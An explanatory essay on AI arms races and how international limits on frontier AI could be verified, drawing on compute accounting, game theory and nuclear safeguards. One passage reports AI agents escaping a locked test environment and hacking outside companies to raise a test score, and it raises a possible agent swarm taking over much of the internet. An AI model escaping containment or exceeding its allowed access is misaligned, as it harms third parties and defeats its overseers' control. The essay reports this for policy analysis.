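# AI arms races and the international verification of limits on advanced AI, with China and non-state actors as cases

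## What would be limited, and what has to be checked

An AI arms race is a contest in which states, and the companies inside them, hurry to build more capable artificial intelligence because they fear that a rival will get there first. Limits on advanced AI are one proposed solution. But a state that accepts a limit gives something up for nothing if its rival cheats. Proposals for international limits therefore usually come with proposals for verification, which is any process for checking whether another party is keeping an agreement. Most of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day.

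### How a frontier model comes about

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which start out random. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers feed the model text, cut into fragments called tokens, and have it predict each next token. After every batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the numbers in the direction that would have improved those predictions. After trillions of tokens, the numbers encode a good deal of language and knowledge. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on tasks that a program can mark, such as coding exercises. The whole process is called a training run. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference, and it does not change the numbers.

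Inspectors will have to consider that training and inference can run on the same chips in the same building, and that a company can use a finished model for its own research long before any customer has access to it.

Both activities consist of huge numbers of arithmetic operations. One FLOP is one such operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 70 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion tokens needs roughly 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, the AI chip usually used for comparison, performs at most about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second. If the chips average 40 per cent of that, because they spend much of their time waiting for data, 10,000 H100s finish the run in about nine days and 1,000 finish it in about three months. The total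 FLOP is the same either way, so a limit on the number of chips, unlike a limit on FLOP, can slow a training run without making it smaller.

Because chips differ, analysts convert mixed stocks into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US research organisation RAND, equates 100 high-end gaming cards with 33 H100s. This ratio is based on peak speed for one kind of arithmetic, and would change somewhat with another kind or if it included memory and the speed of the links between chips. H100-equivalents are accurate enough to estimate the size of a data centre, but not to settle a dispute over a few per cent.

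### Why inspectors would start from hardware

Inspecting a model's internals would be the ideal way to check what it can do, but present techniques are not reliable enough to convince another party, according to *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board. The brief recommends starting with compute, the computing power used to build or run AI and the hardware that supplies it. Frontier training depends on compute, and the amount used has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. Outsiders can detect compute because it takes up space and power. Suppliers can withhold it, whereas nobody can withhold an algorithm once it has leaked. It can also be counted, and its supply is concentrated, with the Taiwanese company TSMC making about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

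Baker and colleagues reach the same conclusion by comparing compute with the alternatives on two criteria: how specific a resource is to large-scale AI, and how much physical space it takes up. Training data and algorithms fail the second because someone can carry either out of a building on a drive. Electricity fails the first. Power stations are hard to hide, but electricity has so many other uses that an inspector trying to account for all of it would intrude on unrelated sites such as steelworks and hospitals. High-end AI chips do fairly well on both criteria.

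But the advantage shrinks over time. Chips improve, factories make more of them, and better algorithms get more out of each operation, so a forbidden capability needs less hardware every year. Baker and colleagues doubt that any regime could keep a given capability out of reach indefinitely. They expect verification only to provide oversight of the newest systems, so that governments can understand them and prepare defences before the same abilities spread.

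### How restraint reached the agenda in 2026

Calls to slow AI down go back at least to 2023, but in 2026 many began to come from inside the leading companies. One reason was that AI was doing more and more of the work of building AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term recursive self-improvement for the end point of that trend, a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. The other reason was an accident that OpenAI revealed on 21 July. Its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). One of the companies was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

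A week later employees of the frontier companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and more than 1,200 by the next afternoon, including senior executives (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, rather than for a slowdown itself. They reasoned that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the technical and governance tools for slowing down together do not yet exist (letter reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). In early September the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws added their support in a letter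 on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), calling coordinated pacing probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued for acting now because AI progress had sped up sharply since the summer, and because a more capable swarm of agents like OpenAI's might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside staff with the same access as employees, much like the bank supervisors who work inside some banks. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits on speed. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei regards the first step as the key to verifying any of this.

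The US government was slow to respond to the industry's warnings, which PBS News, in *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), described as running into political intransigence. But the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, and the government moved to set up an incident hotline with China. Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, outlined legislation built on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei still rejects a stop or a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

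David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that entrench the firms they are supposed to restrain. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports the argument that audits and assessments are fixed costs that a giant can absorb and a start-up cannot, and that they suit a company with one family of models far better than ordinary businesses with many small custom models. The objection has some force against rules that cover everyone, but much less against a rule that applies only above a high threshold of training compute, which most small developers would never reach. Such a rule would also exempt small models that anyone can download and alter, which have long worried safety advocates. Congress had passed no new law by 2 December.

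### Four kinds of limit

**A cap on training size** might forbid any training run above a set number of FLOP, or require permission for one. An inspector then has to learn the true total for every large run. Adding up what developers report is easy, but a developer could stop just short of the threshold and continue later under another model's name. The inspector therefore also needs to know which earlier weights each model started from and how much compute went into those. A blunter version caps the number of chips a party may own. As Baker and colleagues point out, it then no longer matters what the chips are doing. The party declares its stock, and the inspector only has to establish that no other large stock exists. This takes far less inspection, but the cap restricts harmless uses as well as dangerous ones.

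**A full pause.** In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that such a system could be built safely, along with strong public support. The AI Safety Newsletter reported over 50,000 signatories. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another non-profit, has drafted an international agreement with a similar aim. A pause would be simple to check if every data centre shut down, but existing models would presumably keep serving customers. Inspectors would then have to show that chips running permitted inference were not also training a new model. Cloud companies could classify their customers' work, or chips could be locked into small groups that are impractical for training. Neither measure would be enough, because developers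 increasingly use inference to produce training material for other models.

**Tests before deployment.** An inspector needs to know that the model tested is the one that goes into service, and that the developer reported the results honestly. Trying out the public product is not enough, because a government could run an untested model privately for cyber attacks or disinformation, and a dishonest developer might recognise the inspector's queries and send back doctored answers. An inspector can confirm that a model scored below some mark, but whether that mark separates safe models from dangerous ones is a scientific question that inspection cannot answer.

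**A wait before a stronger model helps build the next.** This is the newest of the four ideas. Amodei suggests that a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version and has also postponed pre-training its next model from November to January, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The wording, quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" and bars its use for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models".

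Each phrase is hard for an inspector to check. The inspector has to decide when training ended, which is arguable if the developer keeps refining the model, and whether the model is ahead of the frontier. The inspector also has to establish what the model is being used for. The same model on the same chips could be fixing a billing system one hour and speeding up the next training run an hour later, and no satellite or power meter would reveal the difference. The forbidden work might also need few chips. Evaluators who sit among the staff and can read the logs might catch it, which is a good reason to combine the wait with embedded evaluators.

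It is less clear how much the wait would achieve. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are this short because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written of gaining a year or two. The estimate depends on a single forecasting model, but if it is roughly right, the limit that is hardest to check from outside would also gain rather little time.

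### What the inspecting side has to establish

Much of the checking is the same across these different rules. Inspectors find out which models, data and code the large computers ran, then test those against the rule. Baker and colleagues cover only large-scale work, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months. In their scheme, each party first declares its large stocks of compute and what it used them for. The inspecting side must then establish four things.

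1. The declared uses are truthful. If a developer reports that certain chips trained a certain model on certain data, they did.
2. The declared uses obey the rule. An honest report can still describe a violation, such as a training set that openly includes forbidden biological data.
3. The declared data centres did no other large-scale work. The reported jobs account for the chips' time.
4. There is no hidden compute, either in secret sites or in chips scattered across many small ones.

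If all four hold, compliance follows logically. The scheme grew out of a distinction that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, draws between correctness and completeness. Correctness means that declared items are used as stated, which is the first goal. Completeness means that everything that should be declared has been, which covers the third and fourth. Baker and colleagues added the second because an accurate declaration can still describe activity that breaks the rules.

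The third goal is easy to overlook. The owner of a declared site with 10,000 H100s could accurately report a set of customer services that needs only 7,000 of them. Every service on the list would pass inspection, while the other 3,000 chips could complete the 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP run described earlier in about a month.

A party that wants to cheat needs only one way to do it, and will choose the one least likely to be detected. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of violations of three of the goals and 20 per cent of violations of the fourth, the regime's overall chance of catching a cheat is close to 20 per cent. Spending more on the three stronger checks would barely raise that figure. A party might also commit small violations in two areas, each below the level that inspectors look for, which together add up to a large one. Baker and colleagues suggest guarding against this with a margin,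 for instance by setting the threshold for each check at half the level that the overall rule allows.

Some of the four goals require a state to expose more sensitive information than others. A list of data centres and chip counts reveals relatively little. A full declaration of use would contain model weights, training data and code, which a rival would most like to steal. For the first two goals, the inspecting side therefore needs methods that return only a verdict, ideally just a yes or no, and keep all other information on site.

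## Why rivals race, and when an agreement between them can hold

Inspection is expensive and exposes secrets, so a state will accept it only if restraint is worth having. That depends on why the rivals are racing. The best-known explanation is the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis set out in 1978. A country arms to protect itself, but its neighbour cannot tell whether it is preparing to defend itself or to attack, so the neighbour arms too. Both end up worse off, even if neither wanted anything from the other.

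Fear of a rival's secret progress is enough to start an arms race. Albert Einstein told Newsweek in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. The American scientists went ahead with the first test although some still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, as Emery-Xu, Park and Trager recount in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023).

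### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or to race. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses tables to compare two views of that choice. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work.) The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers show only how each state ranks the outcomes.

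On the first view, the choice is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. So A should race whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. Trust does not help, because a state certain of its rival's restraint would still do better by racing. An agreement can hold only if something changes the payoffs, such as a penalty for cheating.

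On the second view, it is a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here A does best by copying B. Joint restraint and a joint race are each stable once both sides expect them. If A thinks that B will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 5q on average and racing is worth 3q + (1 − q), so holding back is better when q is above one third. Good evidence of B's restraint may therefore be enough for A to hold back, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma such evidence is useless without a penalty for racing.

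Companies may face a similar problem. In the model in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop. But if firms cannot reliably see whether their rivals have stopped, they enter a war of attrition, each waiting for the others to give up first.

### Is racing rational?

The case for racing rests on four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to dominate everyone else), that a country's safety depends on who gets that advantage, and that some rival is already racing or soon will be. Anyone who accepts all four will find the prisoner's dilemma a fair description of the situation. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project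 to acquire AGI.

Supporters of racing also respond to the safety objection, arguing that safety researchers need advanced models, both to study and to help with their work. Slowing the development of these models would therefore also slow the research meant to make them safe.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first grant much of this, then revise the payoffs in three steps. They begin by lowering the value of a joint race from 2 to 1, because a race endangers the winner too. The winner could lose control of its AI, or a rival that expected to lose could start a war to avoid losing. AI that can locate submarines and missile launchers could also weaken nuclear deterrence. As for safety research, they point out that a test is of little use to a developer who cannot risk stopping when a model fails it. And if progress is twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation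 of models.

They then lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because one generation's lead may not be enough to dominate a rival, and a rival that falls behind can steal the leader's model weights or sabotage its data centres. Finally, they raise the value of joint restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation has its own benefits, such as shared safety research and less risk of military escalation.

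The last step matters most. After only the first two, a state never does worse by racing, because it gets 3 either way if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. The game becomes a stag hunt only when joint restraint is clearly better than winning, which assumes that cooperation works. So arguing against racing already requires some confidence in verification.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They consider that case unrealistic because each side's behaviour affects the other's, so a state that races may cause the race it feared. In 2025 they wrote that no race to AGI was under way, citing low government investment and researchers who still moved between countries. That evidence can quickly become outdated. If a race has begun, restraint by one side alone is much harder to defend, but the case for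 a joint agreement is largely unaffected.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about the value of winning and the chance of disaster, which nobody has a good way to measure. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) represents the winner's advantage as a number from 0 to 1 and sets the risk of catastrophe at 15 per cent for a country that races.

### When knowing more makes a race worse

One might expect rivals to race less if they could see each other's progress. This turns out to depend on the kind of race.

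*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Enmity between the teams, e, ranges from 0, where they do not care who wins, to 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

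For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bitter rivals, capability matters more (e = 1, μ = 2)** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Milder rivals, capability matters less (e = 0.5, μ = 0.5)** | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When both teams know their own and each other's capability, close races are the dangerous ones. The leader's safety level is the gap in capability divided by e, so a bitter rival only 0.2 behind pushes the leader's safety down to 0.2. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the big risks, but a weak team wins only if the other is weak too. In this example, openness is therefore more dangerous than secrecy between bitter rivals, but safer between milder ones. Both rows are safest when neither team knows even its own capability, but a government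 can hardly choose not to know how good its own AI programme is.

In this model the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck, using a quantity called decisiveness to measure how much a small lead improves the odds of winning. If one of two equally capable states cuts its safety level by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 52.5 per cent at a decisiveness of 1, which is hardly worth the risk, and to 65 per cent at a decisiveness of 6. They found that open information is more dangerous than secrecy only when decisiveness is high, above about 6 in their main example. Below that, openness is safer because states that learn they are far ahead or far behind can relax, and this benefit outweighs the danger of learning that the race is close.

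Decisiveness tends to be low when nobody knows which approach will work and high when developers are improving an existing technology. Frontier AI may well have dangerously high decisiveness, since much of its progress has come from larger versions of known methods, but nobody has measured it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four historical cases. In the 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, hoping the United States would give up. The Americans could not check, believed they were far behind, and built faster. In 1961 they learned that they had 40 missiles to the Soviets' four. In the space race, by contrast, the public launch of Sputnik revealed that the contest was close and sped it up. South Africa's secret bomb programme did not provoke its rivals into a race, and most countries in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty know they are far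 behind and do not try to catch up. These cases were picked to fit the model, and the missile example fits less well than it first appears, because the United States had over 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of its build-up came after it had learned the truth.

Neither model includes an agreement, but both matter for how one is designed. Inspectors who report that a rival is below the limit reassure the other side. If they also report that the rival is just a few weeks behind, they may start the race that the agreement was meant to prevent.

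### How likely detection has to be

Now take a state that has signed a limit and is considering a secret violation. Let compliance count as zero. If the state gets away with cheating, it gains G. If the other side catches it, it loses L. With a probability p of being caught, cheating is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average. The state has a reason to comply only if that figure is below zero, so deterrence requires

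p > G/(G + L)

If the gain from cheating (G) is 10 and the loss from being caught (L) is 5, the probability of detection (p) must exceed 10/15, or two thirds, to deter cheating. Doubling the loss to 10 lowers the requirement to one half. Harsher penalties can thus make up for weaker inspection, up to a point. If a cheat can find a method that inspectors would detect only 20 per cent of the time, the loss must be more than four times the gain.

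The formula also shows why belief in a decisive strategic advantage makes agreement so difficult. If G is 100 and L is still 5, inspectors need to catch more than 95 per cent of violations. A government that expects AI to settle who dominates the world will think its rival expects the same, and will demand nearly perfect verification.

Detection deters cheating only if it comes in time and leads to a response. If inspectors catch 90 per cent of violations but governments act on only 70 per cent of those, the effective probability is 63 per cent, just short of the two thirds required. Deterrence also depends on the cheat's own estimate of p, so a secret method of detection deters nobody until the other side suspects it exists.

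### Inspection that exposes too much

More inspection could ease the fear of cheating, but states have often refused it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that they refuse because inspection reveals more than compliance. Someone who checks a military base for banned weapons also learns how to attack the base. The paper argues that fear of cheating cannot fully explain arms races, because any state could prove its compliance by letting the other side look wherever it liked. In the paper's model, if inspection revealed only compliance, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

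An agreement has to be transparent enough to deter cheating and secure enough that the inspecting side is not tempted to exploit what it learns. Suppose deterring cheating requires access to 60 per cent of a country's military sites, but access to more than 40 per cent would give the inspecting side a winning advantage. Then no level of inspection would work, even if both countries sincerely wanted the deal.

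Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in several cases. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. It feared the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction looked like evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it could not otherwise be sure about Germany. The main success of that period was a limit on large warships, which each side could check through espionage. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

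The severity of the conflict depends on what other secrets an inspection could expose. Coe and Vaynman contrast two kinds of country. In one, the press is free and civilians own the facilities, so an inspector learns little that is not already public. In the other, the military runs the sites and the government conceals much more. A data centre can be awkward to inspect in either country, because the same building may hold a company's most valuable model, its customers' data and some work for the military.

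AI has the further problem that its civilian and military uses overlap. Nearly all technology is like that to some degree, but Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that the effect on arms control depends on two things: how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. When the uses look alike, inspectors need closer access. When the technology is everywhere, close access exposes more. Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 military technologies and found this pattern:

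| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: few obstacles to a deal | Warships and aircraft: deals with limited inspection |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: deals with intrusive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons and anti-satellite weapons: almost no deals |

They call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone". Their data leave out components such as microprocessors, but they note that most of the excluded technologies would belong there. AI as a whole probably would too. An agreement has a better chance if it covers something narrower, such as very large collections of high-end chips, which have fewer uses and fewer owners than AI. That would make the problem more like nuclear technology, where civilian and military work can look alike but inspectors can examine the work without seeing much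 else.

A technology can also move from one cell to another. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964, partly because military missiles were still hard to tell from civilian space rockets. By the 1970s the missiles sat in underground silos and looked quite different from civilian launchers, and agreements followed. Limits on space technology, by contrast, became harder to agree on as people found more uses for satellites. The same could happen with AI if powerful chips become common in ordinary businesses, which is a reason not to delay negotiations too long.

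The uncertainty that follows a change of leader or social unrest can also make arms control possible between adversaries, according to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

### How long a pause could last

Even an agreement that satisfies all these conditions when signed may not satisfy them two years later. Plan A, a proposal published by the AI Futures Project in 2026, would have to last much longer. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI is at the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training runs take place only in audited clusters. Both sides also make their research transparent.

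In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan examines what it would take for such an agreement to hold. Gan's model has a leader and a follower six months behind, a gap that is assumed rather than measured from the United States and China. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means copying the leader's discoveries. At the start, diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

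If both sides pause, the gap in capability stays the same, but chip factories keep running, and in the model each side's compute doubles every six months. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. A secret programme that begins late in the pause therefore moves faster than one that begins early. If the follower starts cheating 12 months into the pause, it catches up in 8.61 months. If it starts after 24 months, it catches up in 5.74. This catch-up time is the leader's response window, the time it has to detect the violation and act before it loses its lead.

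A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it breaks out and the other does not respond, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. These payoffs again form a prisoner's dilemma. A country that cheats successfully gains 0.7 over compliance, while one that is caught loses 1.5 because the other side resumes racing. The earlier formula then gives a required detection probability of 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent, within the window.

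If monitoring would turn up evidence of a continuing violation an average of m times a month, the chance of at least one finding in w months is 1 − e^(−mw). That chance reaches 32 per cent when m is 0.383/w, so halving the number of months doubles the rate of findings needed to reach it.

Each country will also refuse an agreement if its monitoring cost exceeds 1.5, the amount it gains from joint restraint compared with a race. Gan sets that cost at 27 times m for each country.

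| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of the monitoring needed | Below the gain of 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The cost equals the gain 18.9 months into the pause, when the window is 6.89 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but the two countries would no longer find the deterrence worth paying for.

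If monitoring costs half as much, the critical window falls to 3.45 months and cooperation lasts until month 31.8. By then the 36-month pause in Gan's example has so little time left that the leader would restart before a cheating follower could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the critical window is 13.79 months. The follower's window is only 12 months even on the first day, so the agreement never starts. Slow decisions also shorten cooperation. If the leader needs two months to restart after a finding, the last workable date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.9.

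Faster growth in compute has the same effect. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, cooperation again lasts only until month 10.9. In this model, an agreement that also froze each side's stock of chips would stop the window from shrinking, but inspectors would have to verify the freeze too. Gan suggests adding a verified commitment by both countries to do the same safety research, which makes cooperation more valuable and extends it to month 25.5. *The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain in which the follower gives up one type of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

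Agreements are harder to reach between rivals who are more alike. A follower six months behind the leader but with equal compute would catch up in 4.4 months. These two could reach an agreement at half of Gan's standard monitoring cost, but not at the full cost.

Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost as illustrations, without supporting data, so none of these dates is a forecast. The pause in the example also begins earlier in AI development than Plan A's, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering. The results depend heavily on how dangerous a race is assumed to be. When Gan replaces the game's risks with those of the underlying scenario, in which a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing is so dangerous that the leader would rather fall behind than restart, so its threat to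 restart deters nobody. If a race has only a 28 per cent chance of catastrophe, cooperation is worth less and ends almost at once. The conclusion that the response window shrinks as compute grows, if nothing else changes, is much firmer than the dates.

A breakout also may not achieve much. In Gan's simulation, a follower who cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final level of capability first, in month 39.6. The game therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country can use it against its rival straight away.

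The example is probably too optimistic for two other reasons. First, at the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Even if both countries spent their entire gain on monitoring from the first day, they would have only a 49 per cent chance of catching a violation within 12 months. These odds may deter a government that calculates as the model assumes, but they would not reassure one that feared for its survival. Second, Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out the harm from exposing secrets, which Coe and Vaynman regard as the main obstacle.

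Plan A's negotiators could not simply set one detection deadline for the whole 60-month pause, because the follower would need less time to catch up as the pause went on. A rule that inspectors must find any violation within ten months would be adequate on the first day, when the follower would need 12 months to catch up. A year later the follower would need less than nine months, so inspectors could meet the deadline and still find the violation too late.

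## Nuclear arms control: how inspection was made to work, and where it failed

Nuclear inspectors have worked to detection deadlines since the 1970s, and their record is the best available evidence of what inspection can achieve. Most work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the IAEA check their nuclear material.

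Inspection is difficult because civilian and military nuclear work overlap. Centrifuges that enrich uranium, raising its share of the isotope uranium-235, can make either reactor fuel or bomb material. Reactors also produce plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can extract from the spent fuel. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), an earlier study by the RAND paper's lead author, explains that the IAEA tracks these materials rather than bomb designs because getting the material is the hardest step in making a bomb.

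### Accounting for plutonium and uranium

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which a state might make one bomb. It also estimates how long a state would need to turn each type of material into metal bomb parts. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) gives the deadlines by which inspectors should notice that one significant quantity is missing.

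| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Separated plutonium** | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| **Highly enriched uranium (20 per cent or more uranium-235)** | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| **Plutonium still in spent fuel** | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
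| **Low-enriched uranium** | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The one-month goal is longer than a prepared state would need to make the parts. Critics also think a bomb could require only an eighth to a half of the official amounts.

Accounting starts with a declaration in which the state reports each facility that holds nuclear material, along with its layout. The operator keeps a running account of what enters and leaves. Even a false declaration is useful to inspectors. If it gives a figure for every site, a visit to one of them may be enough to disprove it, whereas inspectors would have to know most of a state's sites to disprove a national total.

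Inspectors then compare the accounts with the material by counting and weighing containers, taking radiation readings and sending samples to a laboratory. Measuring everything precisely would take too long, so they make quick, rough checks of many containers and slow, precise checks of a few. Suppose a store holds 1,000 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, and someone wants to take 8 kg. If they empty four cans, the loss is obvious to anyone who checks one of them, but an inspector choosing at random must check 527 cans for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. If they take 40 grams from each of 200 cans, the loss from each can is harder to detect, but one can in five is now short, so 14 precise measurements give the same chance of finding one.

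Tamper-evident seals and cameras let inspectors rely on their measurements between visits. If a seal is intact and the camera has recorded nobody opening the store, the last measurement still holds. Inspectors also have to check the seals and cameras, since a cheat could replace a seal or interfere with a recording.

About once a year the operator measures everything in the plant, and inspectors work out the balance:

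unexplained difference = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

If a plant starts with 300 kg of plutonium, adds 8,000 kg and sends out 7,900 kg, it should have 400 kg left. If the operator finds only 392 kg, the 8 kg difference is officially called "material unaccounted for". In a store of separate items, such as fuel assemblies, the difference should be zero, and any other figure requires an investigation. In a plant that handles powders and liquids, it is almost never zero, because every measurement has some error and some material sticks to the equipment.

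### When measurement error is larger than a bomb

Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho has a design capacity of about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. It is still unfinished after repeated delays, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026), so these figures describe the design. A significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kg, or 0.1 per cent of the annual flow. The IAEA expects an error of about 1 per cent in a reprocessing plant's plutonium balance, which at Rokkasho would be about 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

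That 80 kg is a standard deviation, so an honest plant would often show differences of this size. To limit false alarms to 5 per cent, inspectors can raise an alarm only when the difference exceeds 1.645 standard deviations, or 132 kg. If someone takes 8 kg, the chance of an alarm rises from 5 per cent to 6. The chance reaches 95 per cent only when the loss is 3.29 standard deviations, or 263 kg, which is more than 30 significant quantities. Lyman cites a similar estimate of 246 kg that Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made in 1990. The expected error of 1 per cent has not changed since.

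More frequent balances would help. Only about 154 kg would pass through the plant in a week, and 3.29 per cent of that is 5 kg, less than a significant quantity. But emptying and measuring a large plant takes about a week, so operators estimate what is in the tanks and pipes while the plant runs. Britain's Thorp plant supposedly had such a system in full operation when a pipe began to leak. Nobody noticed the loss for eight months, and the leaked solution eventually contained 190 kg of plutonium.

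Even a discrepancy in nuclear accounts that has an innocent cause can take years to explain. By 1994, 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for at a Japanese fuel plant in Tokai, apparently because powder had stuck to the equipment. The operator at first refused to cut the equipment open, and resolving the discrepancy took more than two years and $100 million.

Even with these errors, a thief trying to carry out ten bombs' worth of plutonium would still have to get past cameras, seals and radiation detectors. But accounting alone cannot meet the IAEA's goal at such a plant, and the other methods also depend on the host's cooperation. The team behind Rokkasho's safeguards credited their success mainly to open cooperation with Japan and the operator. Lyman points out that a hostile state would not offer this.

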